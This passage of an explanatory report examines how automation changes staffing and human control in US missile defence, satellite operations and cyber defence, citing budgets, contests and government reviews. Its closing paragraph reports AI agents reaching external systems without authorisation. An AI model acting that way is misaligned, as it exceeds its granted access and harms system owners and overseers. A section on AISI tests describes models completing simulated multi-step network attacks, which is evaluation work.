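A shorter reach means more satellites, because each one covers a smaller circle of the Earth. The area of a circle depends on the square of its radius, so the number of satellites rises quickly:

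| Time for a human decision | Reach of each interceptor | Satellites needed for the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 km | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | about 1,780 |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4,000 |

The starting figure of 1,000 is illustrative, and the calculation ignores the interceptor's acceleration and the height of the missile. At $20 million per satellite, also an illustrative figure, the 30 seconds would cost almost $16 billion. Staffing the decision-maker's seat for 20 years, at $150,000 per person per year, would cost about $15 million. Nearly all of the cost of human control in boost-phase defence is therefore in the hardware that gives people time to think, whereas with Patriot the people and their training account for much of it.

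Cost estimates for Golden Dome vary widely, partly because they cover different systems. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost about $175 billion and take about three years. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of space-based interceptors alone at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. In September 2025 Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, estimated that Golden Dome could cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years, depending on what it had to stop.

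Automation would reduce the number of satellites needed, but it would bring back a problem Patriot had, which is that real targets are rare among the objects the system detects. Countries launch rockets into orbit almost every day, and early in flight these can look much like missiles. Most launches are announced in advance, which lowers the risk of confusion. But a mistaken shot at a Chinese or Russian rocket could still start a war, which Golden Dome is meant to prevent.

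The law may also limit automation. Hawley quotes a statute from the 1980s that barred federal agencies from supporting boost-phase defences that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". If it still applies, somebody has to decide before the interceptors launch. Lawyers might argue that a commander who switches the system to automatic during a crisis has made that decision. The commander would then be deciding hours before the launch, without knowing what the satellites would later detect.

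NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also reports that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is true of Patriot's automatic mode only if turning the mode on counts as the critical decision.

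### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where to place a battery, when to use its automatic mode and what it may shoot at. The same rule can therefore cover both a slow drone and a missile defence system with 25 seconds to act, but this flexibility also makes it hard to break. Hawley found that an older requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence, because officials considered it met as long as somebody sat at the control station.

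The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised defensive weapons that don't select people as targets. That condition concerns what a weapon is meant to hit. It couldn't have protected White, because the battery was shooting at what its computer had classified as a missile.

The Department of Defense says the directive is meant partly to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but imposed no major new limits.

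On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the definitions needed tightening but not replacing. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by December.

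Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. Patriot's history supports his concern about testing. Hawley says most serious evaluation already comes so late in development that engineers have little chance to change the design. Faster fielding would leave even less time to find problems such as an order to ready the launchers that also fires them.

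CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it. The F/A-18 case shows why that could help. Tested alone, the launcher would have worked as designed, because the danger came from the combination of a false radar track, a battery in automatic mode and an order from an officer who thought he was only getting ready.

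## Satellite operations: more spacecraft per operator

Satellite operators usually have hours or days to make a decision, because satellites follow predictable paths, while a Patriot crew may have less than a minute to judge a missile. The operators' problem is the number of satellites. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites together now move more than a thousand times a day to avoid possible collisions. The US Space Force is also buying satellites by the hundred and automating their control, yet it wants to double its uniformed force.

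### What satellite operators do

Operators need a link to a satellite to measure its position, receive data about its condition and send it commands, which engineers call tracking, telemetry and commanding. A satellite in a high orbit can stay in view of the same antenna all day, but one in a low orbit crosses the sky in about ten minutes.

Software can do much of the work, though how much varies between satellites:

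| Task | What software can do | What usually goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Contact schedules | Match satellites with antennas | Clashes between important users |
| Health checks | Compare temperatures and voltages with set limits | Readings that make no sense |
| Orbit changes | Calculate and carry out small corrections | Moves that use a lot of fuel or interrupt the mission |
| Collision warnings | Predict close approaches and dodge | Cases in which the other satellite may also move |
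| Faults | Switch to a spare part or a safe mode | Diagnosis and repair |
| Interference | Detect a weak signal and change frequency | Deciding whether somebody is jamming on purpose |

American military and intelligence satellites depend on the Satellite Control Network, which has 19 antennas around the world. GAO found in 2023 that use of the network had averaged 75 per cent over a decade, above the 70 per cent threshold that Space Force officials take from commercial practice. *Space Force Satellite Control Network Is In Urgent Need of Upgrades*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the network makes more than 450 contacts a day, which is about one an hour for each antenna.

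Satellites often need the same antenna at the same time. The Cipher Brief's *For want of a nail the shoe was lost* cites 15,780 such conflicts between January 2021 and June 2022, about 29 a day. The Space Force uses a priority table to decide which contact to move or cancel. Software can apply the table, but people have to write it and update it when a war changes which satellites matter most.

Each of the network's dishes serves one satellite at a time. The Space Force planned to add antennas that could each serve 18 to 20 at once, SpaceNews reported. In 2026 it reset that programme and gave no date for a new competition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Resets Modernization Plan for Its Aging Satellite Control Network*. The Space Force also plans an online marketplace to connect its control centres with commercial antennas. Autonomy could help too, because a satellite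 that checks its own health and calls only when something is wrong needs fewer contacts.

### One crew per satellite, or thousands of satellites per crew

Militaries have traditionally assigned a crew, on duty day and night, to each satellite or small group of similar satellites. Keeping three seats filled around the clock takes about 15 people. That can make sense for a satellite the military can't do without. There will be only four satellites in the next generation of America's high-orbit missile-warning system, so one failure would remove a quarter of them.

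Starlink couldn't staff a separate operator seat for each satellite. The manoeuvre rates that SpaceX reports imply about 9,800 satellites, and staffing a seat for each would take about 48,000 people, three times the Space Force's entire military and civilian workforce. SpaceX reports how often its satellites manoeuvre but not how many people supervise them, so nobody outside the company can calculate its number of satellites per operator.

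A larger constellation also spreads the cost of the software over more satellites. Software that cost an illustrative $100 million to write would come to about $10,000 for each Starlink satellite, but $25 million for each of four missile-warning satellites. At $150,000 per person a year, $25 million would pay a crew of 15 for 11 years. A force with a few satellites of each type may therefore be right to keep some of its crews.

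### How a satellite decides to dodge

Collision avoidance starts with a prediction of where each satellite will be and how wrong that prediction might be. Operators upload their predictions to a shared website, and a Space Force squadron compares them with the paths of other objects every eight hours. When two objects will pass close to each other, software estimates the probability that they will hit. In simplified form:

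$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the predicted distance between the objects at closest approach, $R$ is their combined radius and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in their relative position. The formula assumes the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the path and much larger than the objects.

Suppose a Starlink satellite will pass 300 metres from a dead satellite in 12 hours. Their combined radius is 10 metres and the uncertainty is 100 metres:

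$$P \approx \frac{10^2}{2 \times 100^2}\, e^{-300^2/(2 \times 100^2)} \approx 0.000056$$

That is about one chance in 18,000. An operator using the usual industry threshold of one in 10,000 would do nothing. But SpaceX (2026) told the American communications regulator that its own threshold is three in 10 million, so the Starlink satellite would move. If it increases the distance to 450 metres, the probability falls to two in 10 million and it need not move any further.

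A speed change of only three millimetres per second, made 12 hours before a possible collision, shifts a satellite almost 400 metres along its orbit. The software has to choose a direction that increases the distance from the other object, then check that the new path doesn't lead towards something else. Choosing among the possible escape routes takes a little autonomy, beyond the automation needed to move whenever the collision probability crosses a fixed threshold.

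The calculated probability of a collision depends heavily on the uncertainty. If better measurements had reduced the uncertainty in the dead satellite's position to 50 metres, the probability would be only three in ten billion and no one would need to move a satellite. But an operator who claims an uncertainty of 50 metres when the true figure is 100 hides a risk of one in 18,000. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties and others publish physically implausible paths.

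### A dodge every 76 seconds

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the 182 days from December 2025 to May 2026:

$$\frac{65{,}137 + 142{,}015}{182} \approx 1{,}138 \text{ per day}$$

If a person spent ten minutes approving each one, eight seats would have to be staffed around the clock, which would take about 39 people. At an hour each, it would take about 232 people. A company as large as SpaceX could afford either, so salaries alone don't rule out human approval.

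The stronger objection is that the approval would achieve almost nothing. For warnings at SpaceX's threshold, a reviewer would see more than three million for every one that would have ended in a collision. Many warnings carry a higher risk, but even at one in 10,000 the reviewer would almost never see such a case. Reviewers would have little information beyond the numbers the software had already used, so they would soon approve everything, or reject a maneuver that was needed to prevent a collision.

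People still control the system by setting the collision risk at which a satellite moves. SpaceX's threshold is more than 300 times as strict as the industry's. The additional moves use more fuel, but they don't require more staff, as they would if people had to approve each one.

The number of manoeuvres is rising fast. The latest figure is 39 per cent higher than the 148,696 that *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, an article on Space.com, gives for the previous six months. It is hard to say how much of the longer-term growth comes from crowded orbits, because SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring by the first half of 2025, as de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

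### The Space Development Agency's constellation

The nearest military equivalent is the constellation that the Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building in low orbit to track missiles and carry data. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports plans for 616 satellites in the first three operational batches. Each should last about five years, so the agency will eventually have to replace about 123 a year, or one every three days. Automation can reduce the work of controlling the satellites, but people will be testing new ones continually.

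Contractors do most of the control work. The government owns the agency's two operations centres, and a contractor staffs and runs them. Each satellite maker supplies its own ground system to monitor its satellites' health and plan their manoeuvres, and must operate and maintain that system for as long as the satellites last. A common system combines the missile tracks from different makers' satellites.

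The agency appears not to have published a number of operators per satellite, but the contract for the centres gives a rough ceiling for staff other than the satellite makers' own operators. The contract was worth $816 million for the first two operational batches, originally 419 satellites. If all the money went on salaries of $150,000 a year for five years, it would cover about 1,090 people, or 2.6 per satellite. The real number must be much lower, because the money also pays for equipment, software and ground stations.

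Some of the saving comes from processing data in orbit. A computer on each tracking satellite finds possible missiles in the images and sends down their tracks, much as Dahm proposed in 2010 for drone cameras. A track from one satellite shows only the missile's direction from that satellite, so the ground system needs views from several satellites to work out where the missile is in three dimensions.

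Raytheon agreed to build seven tracking satellites in 2023 and asked to end the contract by the end of that year. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated the system's complexity, including what a satellite must do by itself when it loses its network connection. That required far more software than they had planned.

Running the satellites has also been difficult. The agency launched 42 operational satellites in September and October 2025 and expected to finish checking them in four to six months. Six months later, the companies had not moved them into formal testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. First contact took longer than expected, and Lockheed Martin had not reached one of the satellites. A government shutdown had left the agency with only a small team to help.

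The silent satellite did little harm, because each launch carried 21 satellites and the agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said that 16 or 17 were enough to complete an orbital ring. Spare satellites can also reduce staffing, because no engineer has to be on duty overnight if a fault can wait until morning.

### Why the Space Force wants twice as many people

Breaking Defense's *Space Force leaders prep for FY27 budget jump, personnel increases* (2026) reported that General Shawn Bratton, the Space Force's second-in-command, spoke in January 2026 of doubling the service over the next decade. By September the plan was to add 10,000 people in five years, according to Military Times' *US Space Force to add 10,000 guardians in next 5 years* (2026). The first step would raise the service's authorised uniformed strength by 2,800, to 13,200, in fiscal 2027. General Douglas Schiess, who became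 head of the service in 2026, also hoped to hire 2,000 more civilians.

Schiess told reporters that the Space Force was bringing in AI and other technology to make its crews smaller, "but it's still a people problem" (Albon (2026), in *Space Force Aims for Growth*). John Bentivegna, the service's most senior enlisted member, told senators that it needs more people because its missions are expanding and threats from China and Russia are growing. The plan to defend the United States with interceptors in orbit will add work.

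General Greg Gagnon, who commands the Space Force's combat units, said that Army units and joint headquarters wanted experienced space specialists, but he couldn't release any because they were needed for essential work at home, according to Colorado Politics' *Space Force needs to measure workforce needs* (2026).

Training also takes people away from the control room. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, explained that many space units work continuously from their home bases, with no break to rebuild their skills. The Space Force now wants them to rotate between preparing, being ready and operating. If crews spend half their time off operations, each seat takes 9.8 people instead of 4.9, so software could eliminate half the seats without reducing the number of posts.

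The rotation lets crews practise against an opponent, a need that automatic control doesn't meet. Crews didn't have to do this when nobody threatened their satellites. Schiess told the House of Representatives that one series of exercises puts more than 300 people through a simulated fight in space.

GAO's *Space Force* (2026) found that the Space Force doesn't know how many people it needs and that some units still use staffing figures inherited from the Air Force and other services. In 2023 one command said it was nearly 2,000 military personnel short of what the rotation required. In early 2025 leaders recalculated the shortfall using crew ratios and reduced it to several hundred.

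Formal studies of five units changed their requirements by large amounts in both directions:

| Unit | Posts before | Posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64th Cyberspace Squadron | 104 | 154 | +48% |
| 53rd Space Operations Squadron | 363 | 315 | −13% |
| Combat Forces Command staff | 361 | 270 | −25% |
| U.S. Space Forces – Space | 270 | 385 | +43% |
| 5th Space Warning Squadron | 154 | 126 | −18% |

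The five units needed 1,252 posts before the studies and 1,250 after. The space operations and warning squadrons together lost 76 posts, while the cyber squadron gained 50. GAO doesn't attribute these changes to automation, and five units are too few to show a trend. But the changes are consistent with a force that needs fewer people for established work and more for new tasks.

Space Force leaders told GAO that they most needed cyber and intelligence specialists and more enlisted personnel. Better software for routine satellite control would do little to fill the cyber and intelligence shortages. The service does not appear to have published how many of the 10,000 new people would control satellites and how many would track or counter hostile ones. Some will surely do routine work, because one squadron told GAO it was receiving new systems to operate alongside its old ones without extra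 staff.

Even a large saving in labor might not reduce the Space Force's payroll. In fiscal 2025 the service had filled 13,506 of about 18,000 required posts, so automation would have to eliminate about a quarter of those posts before it had more people than it needed. Smaller savings would mostly relieve overworked staff.

The count of military personnel also leaves out most of the workforce. GAO puts the Space Force at 15,392 people in fiscal 2025, of whom 9,985 were military. Contractors did work equivalent to about 17,100 full-time jobs, and the Air Force supplied another 7,296 people for tasks such as guarding bases. Adding 10,000 military personnel would double the military part but increase the total of about 39,800 by only a quarter. The contractor figure is estimated from spending, so a more expensive software contract could raise it even if nobody was hired.

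### What a dodging rule can't settle

If two satellites are on course to collide and each one's software makes it climb 450 metres, they will still collide, so the operators have to agree in advance which one will move.

SpaceX usually gives another company the first chance to move when that company's satellite passes through the orbits Starlink uses. If a collision risk remains as the satellites approach each other, the Starlink satellite moves. The operators don't have to call each other each time. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the half-year, or one to five times a day, compared with 1,138 automatic manoeuvres. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

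An agreement requires contact with the other operator, but SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their satellites' predicted paths nor contact details. If SpaceX can't reach an operator in a dangerous case, it moves its own satellite and has to hope that the other one stays on course. One Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, caused 1,740 Starlink manoeuvres in the half-year, nearly ten a day. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate. Victoria Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that each side complains about the other's constellations.

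A hostile operator could exploit a satellite that always dodges. If a military satellite has enough fuel for 500 manoeuvres and an enemy forces it to make two a day, the fuel will last 250 days. The enemy might also push it out of position just before a battle. Software can count the approaches, but somebody has to decide whether to keep dodging, accept more risk or respond another way. Publishing a military satellite's predicted path helps others avoid it but also shows an enemy where it will be.

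Collision warnings also don't cover threats that don't involve a collision. A satellite following another from 50 kilometres away has almost no chance of hitting it, so it will never cross the warning threshold, but it could still be taking photographs or preparing to jam signals.

Software also cannot determine from a satellite's path alone why it moved. The satellite may have come closer because its owner wanted to inspect something, its engine failed or it was avoiding debris. Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 manoeuvres in a year. If another country's software misclassified one in 100,000 as a hostile approach, it would raise three or four false alarms a year, and an automatic response to any of them could start a conflict.

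Human approval is much more practical for responses to suspicious approaches than for routine collision avoidance. Suspicious approaches are rarer, and the approaching satellite often takes hours or days to move into position, so a person has time to compare its path with other intelligence and contact its owner. Judging an approach requires trained analysts, and the Space Force says intelligence specialists are among the people it lacks most.

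## Cyber defence: software that finds and repairs flaws

Cyber specialists are among the people the US Space Force most lacks, and the other American services are short of them too. Much of their work is looking for a small detail in a huge amount of material, such as one bad line in a million-line program. Software has become very good at this. In August 2025, seven competing systems found 54 of 63 flaws that organisers had hidden in real programs, and repaired 43 of them without human help. But people still have to check and install the repairs, so finding flaws faster gives them more of that work.

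### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose an attacker sends a picture file that is labelled as having 1,000 pixels but contains 2,000. The program that displays it sets aside memory for 1,000 and writes the rest over neighbouring memory. If the attacker has chosen those extra pixels well, the computer runs them as instructions.

Defenders must first notice that the program never checks the pixel count. Many suspicious lines of code turn out to be harmless, so they confirm the flaw by building a file that makes the program crash. They then repair it by adding a line that rejects files with too many pixels. They test that the program no longer crashes on the hostile file and still opens ordinary ones, then install the new version on every computer that uses it. Meanwhile, other specialists watch the network for intruders, who may have used the flaw before the defenders found it.

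The programs in the August 2025 contest contained 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At an illustrative rate of 200 lines an hour, a specialist reading carefully would need 270,000 hours to read them all once, or a year's work for about 150 people.

Automatic tools can also create work for people by reporting the same flaw many times. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that one system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. If a person needed 15 minutes to recognise each duplicate, reviewing them all would take about 300 hours.

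Watching a network raises a similar problem. Suppose a base's computers record ten million events a day and software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Analysts would get 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 167 hours of work a day. That would fill seven seats around the clock and need about 34 people, not counting the work of dealing with real intruders.

### Two contests without people

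DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its first contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The machines had to find, exploit and repair flaws by themselves. They relied on two older techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that makes a particular line of code run. If a line runs only when three times the input equals 21, the tool tries seven. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the team that won the later contest, explains that the programs were simplified and ran on an artificial type of computer. The first contest therefore proved that the idea could work but didn't test it on software that anyone used.

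The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested teams' systems on real open-source programs. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws for the contest so that a language model couldn't have seen them in training. A repair earned up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late answers earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost points.

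| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws repaired | none reported | 11 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024). The real flaws are those that were already in the programs rather than planted by the organisers. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 of them in the final and found that the systems had repaired 12.

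The table counts a flaw if any of the seven systems found or repaired it, so a user running only one system would find and repair fewer. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 171 points for repairs. Each successful repair earned at most six points, so the team made at least 29.

Older methods could have done much of the searching. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Language models helped most where random changes to an input rarely produce a valid one, such as a properly formatted spreadsheet, or where the system knew which recent code change to examine.

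Reliability separated the teams more than skill did. Three of the seven systems had severe breakdowns. Two stopped scoring after encountering Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. The contest's version took up about a terabyte of disk space. The third system ran out of memory and never recovered. In ordinary use, an engineer could have restarted it in minutes if one were available.

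### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof, a repair, a judgement on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking such items. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* describes the $152 as the cost of finding and patching a flaw, which is more work than a single task.

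The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per successful task, that would cover about 2,360 tasks, far more than there were flaws, so many were probably duplicates. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as repaired gives about $6,600 per repair. This overestimates what a single user would pay, because seven systems were repeating one another's work. Team Atlanta's repairs cost at most about $4,700 each, which assumes it spent its entire allowance. None of these figures includes the cost of the two years spent developing the systems.

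It is unclear whether a person would have cost more. DARPA compared its figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But a bounty pays for finding a flaw and doesn't measure the labour of repairing it. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called $152 "super cheap" compared with the time a person would need, but didn't say how many hours that would be. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the third-placed team, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can finish in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Theori sells such assessments, and he was describing the search for flaws, not the repairs.

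### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

The best evidence on human labour comes from an experiment Zhang and colleagues ran after the final. They gave Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, the 63 planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Its repairs for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic test, but experts who read those repairs found that 20 were wrong.

Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions. This can be worse than no repair, because defenders will treat the flaw as fixed. Other repairs broke something that the tests didn't cover. One fixed a crash in a program that handles images but gave the pixels along some edges the wrong colour.

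Human review now takes much of the time, as it does with battle plans. In the experiment, one person took a week to check the language model's work, or roughly 45 minutes for each of the 53 repairs. The systems in the final took the same time, on average, to submit a repair. At an illustrative $150,000 a year, the week of checking cost about $2,900, which is 24 times the $119.53 spent on the language model for the whole experiment.

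The contest systems did better than this simple set-up, but their repairs still needed checking. Between 16 and 21 per cent of the repairs from the top two teams were wrong. Another team, Shellphish, made no mistakes, probably in part because its software put each repair through extra tests and held back the doubtful ones. But it earned less than a third as many points for repairs as Team Atlanta.

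The systems also had to judge 13 warnings from other tools, eight of which were real. Among the systems that labelled any warnings false, the two highest-ranked got ten and nine right. Labelling every warning real would have scored eight. An analyst who let such software clear each day's warnings would save time but could easily discard a real one.

### Why more discoveries can mean more staff

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. The systems are open source, so anyone can run them.

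Companies that run infrastructure such as power and water have been slower to adopt these tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, but it had to build a new system because their software usually comes as machine code, without the readable source code that language models handle best.

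Suppose a military network team deals with ten flaws a week. Each takes eight hours to repair and four to test and install, for a total of 120 hours, or work for three people. If software writes the repairs and a person takes an hour to check each one, the same ten flaws take 50 hours, including testing and installation, and the team could lose a post or more. But if the software also finds 50 flaws a week instead of ten, checking, testing and installing the repairs takes 250 hours, and the team needs more than six people. The saving disappears once the team has 24 flaws a week to fix.

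Ignoring the extra flaws becomes riskier for the team when an attacker can run the same flaw-finding software, even though the flaws were there all along and nobody had exploited them. Disclosure also sets a deadline. The organisers keep the details of the real flaws found in the final private until the program's maintainers release a repair or a standard 90 days have passed.

Many organisations can't meet a deadline like that. Health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, an American health research official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If a person used to spend ten of those 491 days writing the repair and software now does it in 45 minutes, the total falls by only 2 per cent. Most of the delay must come from other steps, such as testing the repair on unusual equipment and finding a time when the equipment can be switched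 off. A missile battery or a warship is hard to patch for much the same reasons.

### How quickly attacks are becoming automatic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computers. Defenders use many of the same skills to find flaws, so the results are relevant to defence too. In 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

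AISI also measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. The first rate would nearly triple the length in a year, and the second would multiply it almost sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends by a wide margin. It was too early to tell whether they marked a new trend.

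One of AISI's harder tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A 60 per cent success rate is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. An attacker who makes three independent attempts at that rate has a 94 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A defender whose repairs worked only 60 per cent of the time would soon have to stop using the software.

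These results don't show that the models could break into a well-guarded military network. The simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the attacker started with access to them. For task length, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. But AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which lowered the scores, and the newest models completed nearly all the tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to measure their limits.

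### Cyber Command's 6,200 people

US Cyber Command's main operating force, the Cyber Mission Force, defends military networks, hunts for foreign hackers and carries out attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) puts its 2018 size at 133 teams with about 6,200 people, an average of 47 per team. In 2022 the Pentagon received authority for up to 14 more teams, which would require about 650 more people at that average.

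They are a small part of the military's cyber workforce. GAO counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff and more than 9,500 contractors in nearly 440 organisations that conduct cyberspace operations, including those that only keep networks running. GAO looked for savings unrelated to AI, recommending that the Pentagon consider merging similar training courses and some of the organisations that provide network security.

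General Joshua Rudd, who leads Cyber Command, and a commission set up by CSIS and another research institute both want more people, even as software takes over more of the work. Rudd told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that his forces met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". The commission also judged the present structure insufficient and proposed a separate cyber service, starting with about 20,000 people on active duty and 6,000 civilians.

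Cyber Command asked for $138 million for its main AI programme in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before (Breaking Defense, *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*, 2026). The increase looks larger than it is because a separate budget law had already given the command $250 million for AI in July 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). At $150,000 a person, $138 million would pay for 920 people, or about 15 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force at its 2018 size. The request is about 3 per cent of the $4.1 billion requested for the whole command.

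The money is for both attack and defence. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the budget documents, it is meant to help analyse large amounts of data, detect malicious activity and respond "at machine speed". CDO Magazine also lists malware analysis, automated mission planning and staff training. It says the command set up an AI task force in 2024 and plans to create more teams like it. DefenseScoop reported that the earlier $5 million was meant for pilot projects. Rudd said many of the pilots were already affecting operations, but he didn't name any, so outsiders can't tell which systems are in use or how well they work.

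In 2010 Dahm hoped that networks able to withstand attacks by themselves would free cyber specialists for other work. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, similarly said in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026) that AI would automate activities "in lower risk areas" so that cyber staff could concentrate on more specialised skills. Neither she nor Rudd claimed that AI had reduced the number of staff needed, and no public evidence suggests that it has.

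The plan makes sense for a force that is short of experts, but it may not ease the shortage much. Sutton said the military struggles to keep its most experienced operators because private companies pay well. These operators are also best able to spot a faulty repair that passes every test. If software takes over the easy tasks, beginners will have fewer chances to learn the judgement that the remaining tasks require.

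### What software can safely do without asking

Sutton's "lower risk areas" need a definition. A reasonable test is whether someone can undo an action before it does serious harm, and whether a mistake would spread to other systems.

| Action by the software | If the action is a mistake | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| Search a copy of a program for flaws | Wasted computer time | No |
| Try out a repair on a copy | The copy stops working | No |
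| Cut one office computer off from the network | One person can't work until somebody reconnects it | Usually not |
| Install a repair on 10,000 computers | All of them may fail together | Yes, after a trial on a few |
| Change the software of a weapon or medical device | Someone may die before anyone can undo it | Yes |
| Delete data that has no backup | The data is gone | Yes |
| Enter or disable a computer that belongs to somebody else | Damage to a bystander, or retaliation by another state | Yes |

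The contests covered only the first two rows of the table, so DARPA could safely forbid human help. A bad repair lost a team points but couldn't shut down a hospital.

For the actions in the middle, the force has to weigh the cost of acting by mistake against the cost of waiting. Suppose an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and an intruder would do $1 million of damage before a person could respond. Disconnecting the server by mistake would cost $20,000. Waiting has an expected cost of $300,000 and acting at once $14,000, so the software should disconnect the server even though most such alarms are false. If only one alarm in 100 is real, the expected cost is $10,000 for waiting and $19,800 for acting, so the software should ask a person first.

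The same action can belong in different rows, depending on the system it affects. Reconnecting a server takes a minute, which hardly matters in an office but is too long if the server carries radar data to a missile battery whose crew has 40 seconds to decide.

Small reversible actions can also add up to a large one. If software locks any account after several wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out a whole headquarters by entering wrong passwords for everyone. The force can guard against this by limiting how much the software may do alone. For example, the software might disconnect up to five computers an hour and need approval for any more. Keeping someone on duty around the clock to give that approval takes 4.9 people.

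Repairs can go out in stages in the same way. The software might install a new version on ten computers, wait a day, and continue only if they still work. This catches a repair that makes computers crash, but not one that only partly fixes the flaw, because the computers will seem fine until somebody attacks them. An expert still has to read the repair to catch that kind of mistake.

Defensive software also needs limits. In 2026, AI agents run by several developers reached external systems without authorisation, so a force that lets such software act on its networks also has to pay people to supervise it.
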